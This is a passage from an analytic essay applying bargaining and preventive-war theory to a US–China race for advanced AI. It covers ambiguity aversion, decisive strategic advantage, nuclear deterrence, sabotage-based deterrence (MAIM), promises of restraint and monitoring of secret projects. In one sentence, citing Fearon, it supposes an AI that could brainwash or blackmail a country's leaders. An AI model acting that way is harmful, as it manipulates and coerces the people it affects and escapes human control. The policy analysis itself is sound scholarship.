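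The result was very different when the thing being divided was itself ambiguous. Oechssler and Roomets (2023), in *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, put 220 people into pairs that jointly owned an asset. It would pay its final owner €20 if that person correctly guessed the colour of a marble drawn from a bag of 20 blue and yellow marbles, and nothing otherwise. Nobody knew how many marbles there were of each colour. The pairs had five minutes to chat and agree on who would take the asset and at what price. If they failed to agree, they lost the asset.

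Almost 32% of the pairs failed to reach a deal. In two earlier experiments, the assets were safe or had known odds. More than 97% of pairs agreed within four minutes in one, which used similar bargaining, and only about 10% of participants failed to reach a deal in the other. Oechssler and Roomets suspect that ambiguity caused the failures, perhaps because people guessed that their partners would value the asset very little and made them very low offers. They have no conclusive evidence for this, and they did not run the same bargaining with a safe asset for comparison. The worst-case rule does not obviously explain the failures, since both partners got nothing for the asset when they failed to agree.

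About 44% of participants were ambiguity-averse, 45% were neutral and 11% preferred unknown odds. If governments had similar attitudes, it would be unusual, but not impossible, for both sides to prefer unknown odds.

Risk can cause disagreement even when the odds are known. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* reports more disagreement over a risky sum than over a certain one. It attributes this to people having different ideas of a fair division when there is risk, since the person who bears the risk may expect to be paid for it. A treaty that left one state more exposed than the other to unexpected developments in AI could cause the same dispute about fairness.

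Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, most of them senior civil servants with influence over their governments' positions. The policymakers were generally ambiguity-averse, and Berger and Bosetti conclude that this was not necessarily because they had trouble calculating probabilities. Neither the policymakers' country nor their skill with numbers made a significant difference to their attitude to ambiguity.

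These officials were choosing between urns, and Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that such bets are far from the decisions policymakers face at work. They also note relatively little evidence that people's choices about urns predict what they do elsewhere. If the finding applied to AI negotiators, it would make the case of two optimists less worrying. It would not show that caution favours a deal, because that depends on whether the negotiators see the race or the treaty as the greater unknown.

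## Decisive advantage and stakes that seem impossible to divide

An agreement on AI could divide computing power in almost any proportion, such as 55% to 45%, because advanced chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. The power that comes from using the chips may be harder to divide. If a slightly better AI system let its owner dominate every rival, a state with 45% of the chips could end up with nothing.

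To see how this affects a negotiation, suppose that only one side can end up dominant, and that A's chance of being that side is

aᵏ ÷ (aᵏ + bᵏ),

where a and b are the two sides' shares of the chips and k measures how much a lead matters. If k is 1, having 55% of the chips gives A a 55% chance. If k is 20, it gives A a 98% chance.

In the earlier war example, both sides preferred any settlement worth between 0.5 and 0.7 to A. With k at 1, giving A 50% to 70% of the chips would produce such a settlement. With k at 20, the range is only 50% to about 51%. A bargaining range still exists, but it may be narrower than the error in any count of the chips. A secret training method that made A's chips 5% more productive would raise A's chance from 50% to 73%. Nobody knows how large k is for AI, and the two sides could not find out by exchanging files.

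### The case for a decisive lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that a state might gain from advanced AI. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its adversaries, perhaps through a sudden cyberattack on their critical infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from some actions. With a "strategic monopoly", nuclear weapons would no longer deter it, and it could decide its rivals' fate. Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage.

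They suggest that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence in several ways. It might locate hidden submarines, find mobile missile launchers, or make it possible to shoot down retaliatory missiles. They also expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to speed up all later military research, so a state that owned it would not have to rely on any one of these methods. They compare that state's superiority to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs.

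A small lead could become decisive if AI took over AI research completely. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They argue that even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A state that started six months before its rival would make as much progress in those six months as it previously would have made in five years. If the rival then sped up equally, it would still be six months behind, but the gap in capability would be ten times larger than before.

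Hendrycks and colleagues think that such a lead might last for years or indefinitely, and that rivals would sabotage a project rather than accept this. Vaynman and Volpe, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each milestone so close together that none would have time to remake the international order before the others caught up. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed well with Western ones despite American export controls. They add that a leader would be less inclined to gamble on its lead because it would be unsure how large or durable that lead was.

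Whether six months is enough also depends on how quickly a state can turn research into weapons. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, a state still needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Fearon makes this point in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, the chapter in which he doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike.

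### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that relative size matters much less than it once did because a nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. By the same reasoning, a state that grew enormously rich through AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

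Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can prevail if it cares more about the stakes.

To change this, AGI would have to make possible either a strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons before the enemy could use them. A cyberattack might instead disable the enemy's command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

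The defender would have many countermeasures besides decoys and disconnected networks, and most of them do not require AGI. It could choose its plans by tossing coins in private, which no AI could predict. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. A state facing excellent missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Worry about American missile defences already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances.

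Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could test it. Simulations might help, but nobody could check their assumptions against a real attack.

As a simplification, suppose a strike has 1,000 independent steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step is 99.99% reliable, the strike has a 90% chance of success. If each is 99.9% reliable, the chance is only 37%. The attacker would have to know which reliability figure was right without ever having run a full test, and it could lose several cities if it were wrong.

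Fearon grants that AGI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that this could make a crisis more dangerous because each side would fear a strike by the other. The arms race to restore deterrence would carry risks of its own. AGI might also help a state seize territory that its nuclear rival did not consider vital. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in that case.

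He objects to arguments that assume AI could have any power the laws of physics permit. If such powers were a serious prospect, he says, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere.

Fearon's argument is strong against a strategic monopoly over a state with well-protected nuclear forces, but weaker against subnuclear dominance. A government that expects to survive but to lose every dispute below the nuclear threshold may still feel it is about to lose nearly everything it cares about.

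### A lottery for an indivisible prize

Suppose Fearon is wrong and whoever wins the race will take the whole prize. In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.1. If the two sides drew lots with the same odds instead, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. Both would prefer the draw, even though they can't divide the prize.

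Powell shows that two sides in a dispute over something indivisible can always do better than any costly way of settling it by holding a lottery with the same odds and none of the costs. His proof assumes that they agree on the odds. Two governments with different forecasts could find that no lottery satisfies both, just as they could find that no split of a divisible prize does.

The loser of the draw would have reason to fight. If A loses, the agreement leaves it with nothing, but it still has its army, and a war would be worth 0.5 to it. If B loses, a war would be worth 0.3 to it. Each side can foresee that the other would refuse to accept defeat. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves legal costs only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. In his model, war settles the dispute because it eliminates the loser.

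Powell therefore treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. He was responding to a growing literature that gave such stakes a larger role in international disputes. Hassner, for example, had argued that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Goddard had argued that a territory comes to look indivisible because of how each side justifies its claim. Powell argues that such beliefs may make states bargain harder but do not explain why states fight instead of drawing lots.

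An AI race would be a kind of lottery, and a treaty that divided AI chips between the states would set each state's odds of winning. Unlike the winner of an ordinary lottery, the winner of a race for decisive advantage could force the loser to accept the result. But a state that saw itself losing might attack before the race was over.

### How likely a decisive edge has to be to prevent a deal

Suppose one state leads in AI and another trails. An attack now would be worth 35% of the gains from AI to either state, so fighting would waste the remaining 30%. They are considering a deal that gives the leader 55% of the gains and the trailing state 45%. With probability q, however, the leader's advantage will prove decisive, and the leader will then ignore the deal and take everything.

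The trailing state expects to receive its share of the 55:45 split only if the edge turns out not to matter, so the deal is worth 0.45 × (1 − q) to it. It would accept the split if it were sure of receiving its share, but once q exceeds about 0.22 it attacks instead.

The leader can compensate by offering the trailing state a larger share if the leader's edge is not decisive. The trailing state then needs a share of 0.35 ÷ (1 − q).

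| Chance that the edge is decisive (q) | Value of the 45% offer to the trailing state | Share it needs if the edge is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 39% |
| 0.22 | 0.35 | 45% |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 70% |
| 0.65 | 0.16 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | More than everything |

A leader that agrees about q would offer any of these shares, up to 100%, rather than attack. Its chance of taking everything makes up for what it gives away, so it always expects 0.65 overall, compared with 0.35 from attacking. A deal is therefore possible until q exceeds 0.65. Above that, even a promise of the whole prize in the other case is not enough.

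But the larger shares depend on a second promise, which the leader might also break. If q is 0.5 and the edge turns out not to be decisive, the leader is supposed to hand over 70% and keep 30%. If attacking would still be worth 35% to it, it would rather attack. Powell's general rule is that a state cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could secure by force. The leader can therefore credibly promise at most 65% when its edge is not decisive, so a deal is possible only while q is at most about 0.46. Between 0.46 and 0.65, a deal would require somebody to hold the leader to its word, even though the leader would not yet be dominant.

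When q is above 0.65, the trailing state also needs a share of the prize in the case where the leader's edge is decisive. If q is 0.8, for instance, it needs about 19% in that case, even if it gets everything when the edge is not decisive. By Powell's rule, a state that can take everything by force cannot credibly promise anything, so the deal would be possible only if others could enforce the promise against a dominant power.

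### The leader's edge in the eyes of its rival

The trailing state will act on its own estimate of q. In another chapter of the collection, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A government that expects its rival to gain complete control of the technology may attack to prevent this, even if such control was never possible. In the example, a trailing state that puts q at 0.5 rejects the 45% offer, even if Fearon is right that the true figure is close to zero.

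The leader would find it hard to correct this mistake. If nobody can test a disarming strike or estimate its odds, neither the attacker nor its target can be sure whether it would succeed. By Fearon's argument, this uncertainty should make a leader hesitate to strike, but it may not reassure a rival that judges the danger by the worst case. Exchanging files would not help much, because the leader has no proof to share.

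*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which the United States builds a state-run AI project and keeps control of it, but gains neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He acknowledges that the US government has little influence over beliefs about AGI compared with companies, which have strong reasons to promise dramatic results because such promises attract investment. The forecasts that help American laboratories raise money may therefore also increase the q on which Beijing acts.

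He also warns against assuming that China's leaders are afraid. They might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. A government that thinks this way would give q a low value and might accept an ordinary deal.

### Promises to share the benefits

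A leader can make its rival less afraid of losing by promising it a share of the gains. Mueller calls this general approach "reassure and reward". The leader offers benefits, such as joint AI development or technology exchanges between firms, so that the rival prefers the present situation to an attack.

Suppose the leader in the example promises the trailing state 45% of the gains even if its own edge proves decisive. The trailing state needs only partial trust in this promise. It has to believe that the chance of a decisive edge followed by a broken promise is no more than about 0.22. If q, the chance of a decisive edge, is 0.5, it has to think the leader at least 56% likely to keep its word.

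A dominant state might keep a promise to share its income with a rival because it could easily afford to. If AI multiplied its economy by ten, a tenth of its new output would equal everything it produces today. But the rival stands to lose more than wealth, and a share of income would not settle who controls Taiwan or whether the rival's government survives.

Mueller is cautious about relying on rewards. A state's reputation changes slowly, peace agreements can collapse, trade can stop and friendly intentions can turn hostile. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, and when the agreement leaves both sides with little reason to break it. The leader has reason to keep providing rewards partly because its rival could otherwise attack or retaliate, and a decisive advantage would remove that threat.

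The leader could instead share the technology before anyone is dominant. This would reduce q, because a rival with similar models and chips is harder to overtake. If sharing lowered q from 0.3 to 0.2, the original offer of 45% would be worth 0.36 to the trailing state, slightly more than the 0.35 an attack is worth. But Mueller points out that shared technology also tends to increase a rival's ability to attack. If sharing raised the value of an attack to 0.4, the deal would fail again.

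Sharing chips would help only if the leader could not take them back. To prevent smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that stop working without regular authorisation or when moved to a forbidden place. If the leader alone controlled the authorisation, it could later switch off every chip it had shared. The recipient would then rely on the leader's goodwill, as it would with a promise of money.

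Joint ownership would avoid this problem because no single state would control the decisive system. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project to build superintelligence. Mueller suggests that even a consortium without China could reassure Beijing somewhat, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain it.

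He also considers having a country deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, so that a rival could punish it for breaking a promise. This would be difficult for the United States, whose AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with many duplicate facilities. It would also reassure a rival only if the rival believed it could still do enough damage after the leading country had become dominant.

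If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons are the means of enforcement most likely to still work when one state has a large lead in AI. Suppose they guaranteed the trailing state 0.2 of the prize. It would then accept the 55:45 deal until q exceeded 0.4, instead of 0.22, without having to trust the leader. If they guaranteed it 0.35, it would accept the deal at any q. But a nuclear threat is most believable when a state's survival is at stake, and much less believable in a dispute over who profits from AI. North Korea's weapons protect its government but have not made the country rich. States with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on their behalf would lack even this guarantee.

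## Preventive attack when nobody knows how far power will shift

A government that expects to grow weaker may attack while it is still strong, because its rival cannot credibly promise to be moderate later. This commitment problem can arise even when neither side knows how far power will shift.

### An uncertain shift in two periods

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A is stronger in the first period and would win a war then with probability 0.6. The winner keeps the prize in both periods, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so fighting in the first period is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A.

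To avoid the war, B can give A at most the whole prize in period one, which is worth 1. B can also promise A a share of the prize in period two, but A knows that B will then give it no more than it could get by fighting. That amount is 0.5 if A's chance of winning is still 0.6, and zero if its chance has fallen to 0.1.

If both sides were sure of the fall, peace would be worth at most 1 to A, so A would attack and expect 1.1. Yet both would prefer a deal that gave A all of period one and 0.2 of period two. A would get 1.2, and B would get 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war. The deal fails because B would have no reason to hand over the 0.2 in period two.

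Now suppose that nobody knows whether power will shift, and that both sides put the probability of the fall at q. The most that peace can be worth to A is

1 + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 1.5 − 0.5q.

A attacks if q is greater than 0.8. Exchanging files would not prevent the war, because both governments already have the same information and agree on the odds.

In this example, uncertainty gives A no extra reason to fight. An 80% chance of falling from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers A's chance of victory by 0.4 on average, and a certain fall of 0.4 would also leave A indifferent between war and peace. A fights because the expected shift is too large for B to compensate. But uncertainty means A can regret its choice. If q is 0.9, A starts a war that has a one in ten chance of being unnecessary, and if q is 0.7, A keeps the peace and will probably get nothing in period two.

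War is possible at a lower q when A and B have different forecasts. If A puts q at 0.7, it wants a share of at least 0.95 in period one. If B puts q at only 0.2, it expects to gain little by waiting and will give up no more than 0.9.

The threshold also depends on who makes the final offer in period two. If A made it, A could demand everything except what B would get by fighting. That would leave A with 0.7 if power had not shifted and 0.2 if it had. Peace could then be worth at least 1.2 to A, so A would not attack at any q.

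### Weapons that may or may not spread

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models the same problem over an unlimited number of periods. Two states bargain over a prize, and after each peaceful period, either may acquire a new military technology by chance. Both states know the odds and how much the technology would change the balance of power, but not when it will arrive. Earlier models assumed that states foresaw such shifts perfectly.

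Once both states have the technology, they have no further shift to fear, so they settle. The danger comes earlier. Suppose only A has it. Let p₁ be A's chance of victory now, p₂ its chance once B has the technology too, and λ the probability that B acquires it in any one period. War costs A cA and B cB in every period from then on, and each period counts for δ times as much as the one before. Rearranged slightly, Bas and Coe's condition for an attack by A is

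[δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × λ × [(p₁ − p₂) − (cA + cB)] > 1 − (p₁ − cA).

The right-hand side is the most that B can offer A in each period before the shift, beyond what A would get from war. The left-hand side is the loss A expects from the shift, after allowing for the costs of war. If the fall in A's chances is smaller than the combined costs, A never attacks.

Bas and Coe's numerical examples set δ at 0.9 and each side's cost at 0.1. With those values, a state whose chance of victory would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 attacks if its rival has more than an 11% chance of acquiring the technology in each period. If the state's chance of victory would fall only from 0.75 to 0.5, the rival's chance of acquiring the technology in each period would have to exceed 78% for the state to attack.

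In practice, a rival's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances. A may then prefer to put off war and its losses until B seems close to success, but B may succeed sooner than expected. In a later model of nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that this watching and waiting can produce both surprise proliferation and "mistaken" preventive wars.

War can also break out before either state has the technology. In one of the 2012 examples, A would have a 60% chance of winning a war today. In each period, B has a 25% chance of acquiring the technology and A has a 1% chance. If B alone acquired it, A's chance of winning would fall to 10%. A attacks immediately, even though the two would stay at peace if either got the technology first. A is also more likely to attack if it expects a war later anyway, because that makes peace now less valuable.

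Bas and Coe expect such early wars to be rare when states do not know what the next technology will be. Most new technologies barely change the balance between two states, so the expected shift is small. Early war becomes more likely when both sides know which technology is coming, expect it to matter a great deal, and think one of them will get it first.

### Muskets, atomic bombs and the 1967 war

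Bas and Coe apply the model to three historical cases. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes in northern New Zealand obtained muskets from European traders and began raiding tribes further south that had none. The northern tribes expected to lose their advantage soon, when the traders reached the other tribes. The wars that followed lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the native population by more than a quarter.

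The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb. American intelligence in the 1940s expected a Soviet test by 1953 and thought one in 1951 or 1952 unlikely, but the test came in 1949. Historians usually explain American restraint by the cost of a war for which the country was unprepared, or by moral objections to starting one. Bas and Coe suggest that officials may also have waited because they thought they had time. Rearmament took only two years once the United States decided on it. Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot show which explanation is right. The date of the Soviet bomb was also partly a secret, since Moscow knew more about its progress than Washington did and took care to hide it.

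The third case is the war of June 1967. Neither Israel nor Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon, but Israel was much closer to having one, which, according to the model, gave Egypt a strong reason to attack. Some historians now argue that Israel struck first partly because it feared an attack on its nuclear facility at Dimona. Bas and Coe acknowledge that this account is controversial. Even if it is right, the case supports the model only indirectly, because the attacker was Israel, the state whose power was about to grow.

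Nobody has seen what artificial general intelligence would do in a war, whereas Egypt had seen what nuclear weapons did for other countries. By Bas and Coe's reasoning, this ignorance should make an early attack less likely. But they assume that states expect an unknown technology to have modest effects, as most earlier ones did. A government may not expect this of AI if companies and its own advisers say that AI will be decisive.

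Bas and Coe also leave treaties out of the model, because they assume that neither side can monitor the other well enough to enforce one. The model therefore shows what may happen if rivals cannot agree to slow down, but not whether they can reach such an agreement.

### Who would have reason to attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash develop a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI. Using three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the paper finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

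The two-period example suggests one reason a monopolist would be more dangerous. Suppose A alone has AGI and would win a war with probability 0.9, but only 0.5 if B caught up. Compare A with a trailing state that would win with probability 0.4 today, but only 0.1 if its rival got AGI first. The table shows how likely the shift must be before each would attack, including when AI makes the second period worth ten times as much as the first.

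| State considering an attack | Both periods worth 1, war costs 0.1 | Period two worth 10, war costs 0.1 | Period two worth 10, war costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist that may lose its lead | Above 0.25 | Above 0.025 | Above 0.025 |
| A trailing state that may fall further behind | Never | Above 0.20 | Never |

When the periods are equally valuable, the trailing state expects so little from war that its rival can always satisfy it with concessions from the present prize. The monopolist expects nearly everything from war, so it is much harder to satisfy. A more valuable future makes both more willing to attack, because the rising state can offer only what it has now, which becomes small compared with what is at stake later.

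War between nuclear powers would cause losses far greater than 0.1. In the last column, the monopolist would rule out attacking only if its losses from war reached about 8.9 of the 11 at stake. A nuclear war could easily cause losses that large, which fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the absolute risk is low. The United States also let its atomic monopoly end without a war, which is evidence against assuming that a monopolist will attack.

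Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. The case assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, but these assumptions also give a rival a strong reason to stop the race by force. A government could reply that its rival does not expect a decisive advantage, but it would then be relying on the rival to reject the government's own reason for racing.

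### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could try to disable it without starting a full-scale war. Suppose q is 0.7 in the original two-period example. Peace is worth up to 1.15 to A, so A would not go to war for 1.1. But if A could reduce q to 0.4 with an operation that lowered its payoff by 0.05, it could expect up to 1.25. Sabotage can therefore tempt a state that would not go to war. It can also replace a war that would otherwise happen. If q is 0.9, A would rather reduce it to 0.6 by sabotage, for up to 1.15, than fight. These figures ignore retaliation.

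Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make this temptation a source of stability. Under their scheme, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), every major power knows that its rivals will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. Sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. States have little reason to attempt dominance if they know they will fail. The proposal also includes measures to stop AI capabilities from spreading and to keep a country competitive.

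In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that the threat of preventive attack is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify an attack. A state that expected to reach superintelligence before it was hit might speed up, since superintelligence would let it prevent the attack.

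A state also cannot tell when to strike, because even its rival does not know which training run might lead to a decisive advantage. Mazarr thinks that two powers watching each other for such a moment would be dangerously prone to error. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because Cold War stability depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

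Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants them to make their societies and AI infrastructure harder to damage, for instance by dispersing and hardening facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting its pace.

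Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one state complete dominance. In the two-period example, if A knew its power would fall only from 0.6 to 0.5, peace could be worth up to 1.4 for A, well above the value of war. If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, the fear of a sudden shift returns. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden advantage might act dangerously, whether or not they were right, but he sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders expect one now.

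### Promises of restraint while rivals are unsure

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States might do this and finds that the promise is very hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. The promise is easier to make credible if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one against them.

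The chance of an attack on the rival's survival is the product of these probabilities, so doubt about any of them lowers it. Suppose a rival in A's position in the two-period example is sure that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will get it. American promises must then persuade the rival that the chance of such an attack is below 80%. If the rival instead gives each of those two steps an 80% chance, the chance of an attack on its survival is at most 64%, and it will not attack first even if it completely distrusts the United States. A promise might also need to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

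Many of the usual ways to make a promise believable work poorly here. A state can often show good faith by accepting a loss that a hostile state would refuse, but a state that planned to crush its rivals would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would accept the loss too. Public promises put a leader's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to do so.

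*Demonstrating Restraint* describes an escrow arrangement as more promising. Under it, the United States would lose valuable assets if it broke its promise. However, the assets would have to be worth more to it than domination, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial after rapid economic growth. US intentions may also change, either under a new administration or once the present leaders had unprecedented power.

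The strongest guarantee would make domination technically impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems had this limit and that no secret systems existed. The systems would also have to pass the limit on to any successors they helped build. Developers cannot yet make even current models refuse requests reliably, and ordinary scientific research by an AI system could still lead to new weapons.

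The paper proposes combining several weaker measures, such as sustained diplomacy and rules on sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave. These measures may be enough for a rival already unsure whether it is in danger. But the United States does not control that uncertainty, and progress in AI could remove it before American promises became more reliable.

### Would leaders really attack?

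Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a race would make war more likely but give several reasons to doubt that states would launch a preventive attack. One is that superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. In the two-period example, such policymakers would put q close to zero. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will scale to superintelligence.

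An attack might also fail. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves customers, whereas the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 were plainly weapons.

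They do not consider these reasons conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a government might do so again if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. A war might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

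## Whether better forecasts make preventive attack more or less likely

Uncertainty about a shift in power can make a state consider attacking. Whether a better forecast would make an attack less likely depends on what that state believed beforehand.

In the two-period example, A has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but that chance may fall to 10%. A attacks if it thinks the fall is more than 80% likely, because B then cannot offer enough in the first period to make up for the loss. Suppose a public and perfectly accurate forecast reveals, before the two sides bargain, whether the fall will happen.

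If both sides initially put the probability of the fall at 0.5, they would keep the peace without the forecast. With it, they have a 0.5 chance of learning that the fall is coming, in which case A attacks, so the risk of war rises from 0 to 0.5. If both sides start at 0.9, A would certainly attack without the forecast. With it, they have a 0.1 chance of learning that no fall is coming, in which case they settle, so the risk of war drops from 1 to 0.9.

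A perfect forecast makes the risk of war equal to the probability that the shift is coming. It therefore raises the risk when beliefs start below the threshold and lowers it when they start above. Below the threshold, B could compensate A for an average loss. The forecast ends that arrangement, just as nobody can insure a house once everyone knows it will burn down.

In this example, the forecast changes only the expected payoff of B, the rising state. B makes the offers and gives A only as much as a war would, so A expects 1.1 with or without the forecast. If the starting belief is 0.5, B expects 0.9 without the forecast and 0.8 with it. If the starting belief is 0.9, B expects 0.7 without it and 0.72 with it. A rising state therefore has reason to oppose a joint forecast if its rival would not otherwise attack, and to welcome one if its rival is about to attack.

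### Forecasts that are sometimes wrong

No forecast of AI will be perfect. The table shows the risk of war when the forecast is right 70%, 90% or 100% of the time. In each case, the forecast is equally reliable whatever course AI takes, and both sides know how reliable it is.

| Starting belief that the fall is coming | No forecast | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
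| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

If A's initial belief is 0.5, a forecast that is right 70% of the time does not make war possible, because bad news raises that belief only to 0.7. War becomes possible once the forecast is right more than 80% of the time.

In the bottom row, the 70% forecast prevents more wars than the perfect one. It gives good news 34% of the time, and that news lowers A's belief from 0.9 to about 0.79, just under the threshold. Most of the good news is wrong, because the fall was very likely to begin with. A knows this but still settles, because B gives up almost the whole first-period prize. A more accurate forecast gives false good news less often, so there is more war.

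These results depend on the size of the possible fall. A would not attack over a small fall even if it were sure the fall was coming. A convincing forecast of slow, uneven progress, such as Mazarr's, would therefore calm a frightened government whatever it believed before. A forecast that a breakthrough is distant has a similar effect in Bas and Coe's model, where a state attacks only if its rival is likely enough to acquire the technology soon.

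### When the rising state can choose

So far, this section has treated the shift in power as outside governments' control. But governments decide whether to pay for weapons programmes, and a government may choose not to build a weapon if it expects that doing so would lead to an attack.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, whereas theories of preventive war often treat them as a by-product of economic growth. In their model, if the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters the rising state from investing, so neither the shift nor the war takes place.

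In a variant of the two-period example, A's chances fall only if B spends 0.1 on a new weapon. If A sees B building the weapon, A attacks, and B gets 0.7 from the war less the 0.1 it spent, or 0.6. B gets 0.9 if it doesn't build, so it doesn't. A perfect public forecast that the weapon would work therefore causes no war in this case, although the same forecast caused a war half the time when B had no control over the shift.

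Secret investment is harder to deter. Debs and Monteiro assume that the other state detects it only with some probability. When attack and investment would both otherwise be worthwhile, their condition for peace is

(1 − probability of detection) × effect of militarization ≤ cost of investment.

The left-hand side is the rising state's expected gain from building in secret. If the investment costs 0.1 and would shift the division of the prize by 0.2, the rival needs at least a 0.5 chance of detecting it to deter the rising state from building. The required chance rises to 0.8 for a shift of 0.5, and to about 0.89 for a shift of 0.9.

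Governments therefore need better monitoring if they forecast larger effects from AI. Suppose two governments have an inspection system that would catch 60% of secret projects. That is enough to deter cheating while both expect a successful project to be worth 0.2. If a joint study persuades them that it would be worth 0.5, the same inspections are no longer enough, even though neither government has become more hostile and the study may be right. Governments also need better monitoring if they forecast that projects will cost less. With a cost of 0.05 and an effect of 0.5, inspections must catch 90% of secret projects to deter cheating.

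The condition includes only the wasted investment as a penalty for being caught. In the two-period example, B would also lose 0.2 if attacked, because it gets 0.9 from peace and 0.7 from war. Including that loss lowers the necessary detection rate from 0.8 to about 0.57.

### Attacks without proof

If monitoring is worse than the condition requires, neither side can settle on a simple policy. If A never attacked without evidence, B would build. But if B always built, A would always attack, and B would have wasted its money. So B sometimes builds, and A sometimes attacks without evidence.

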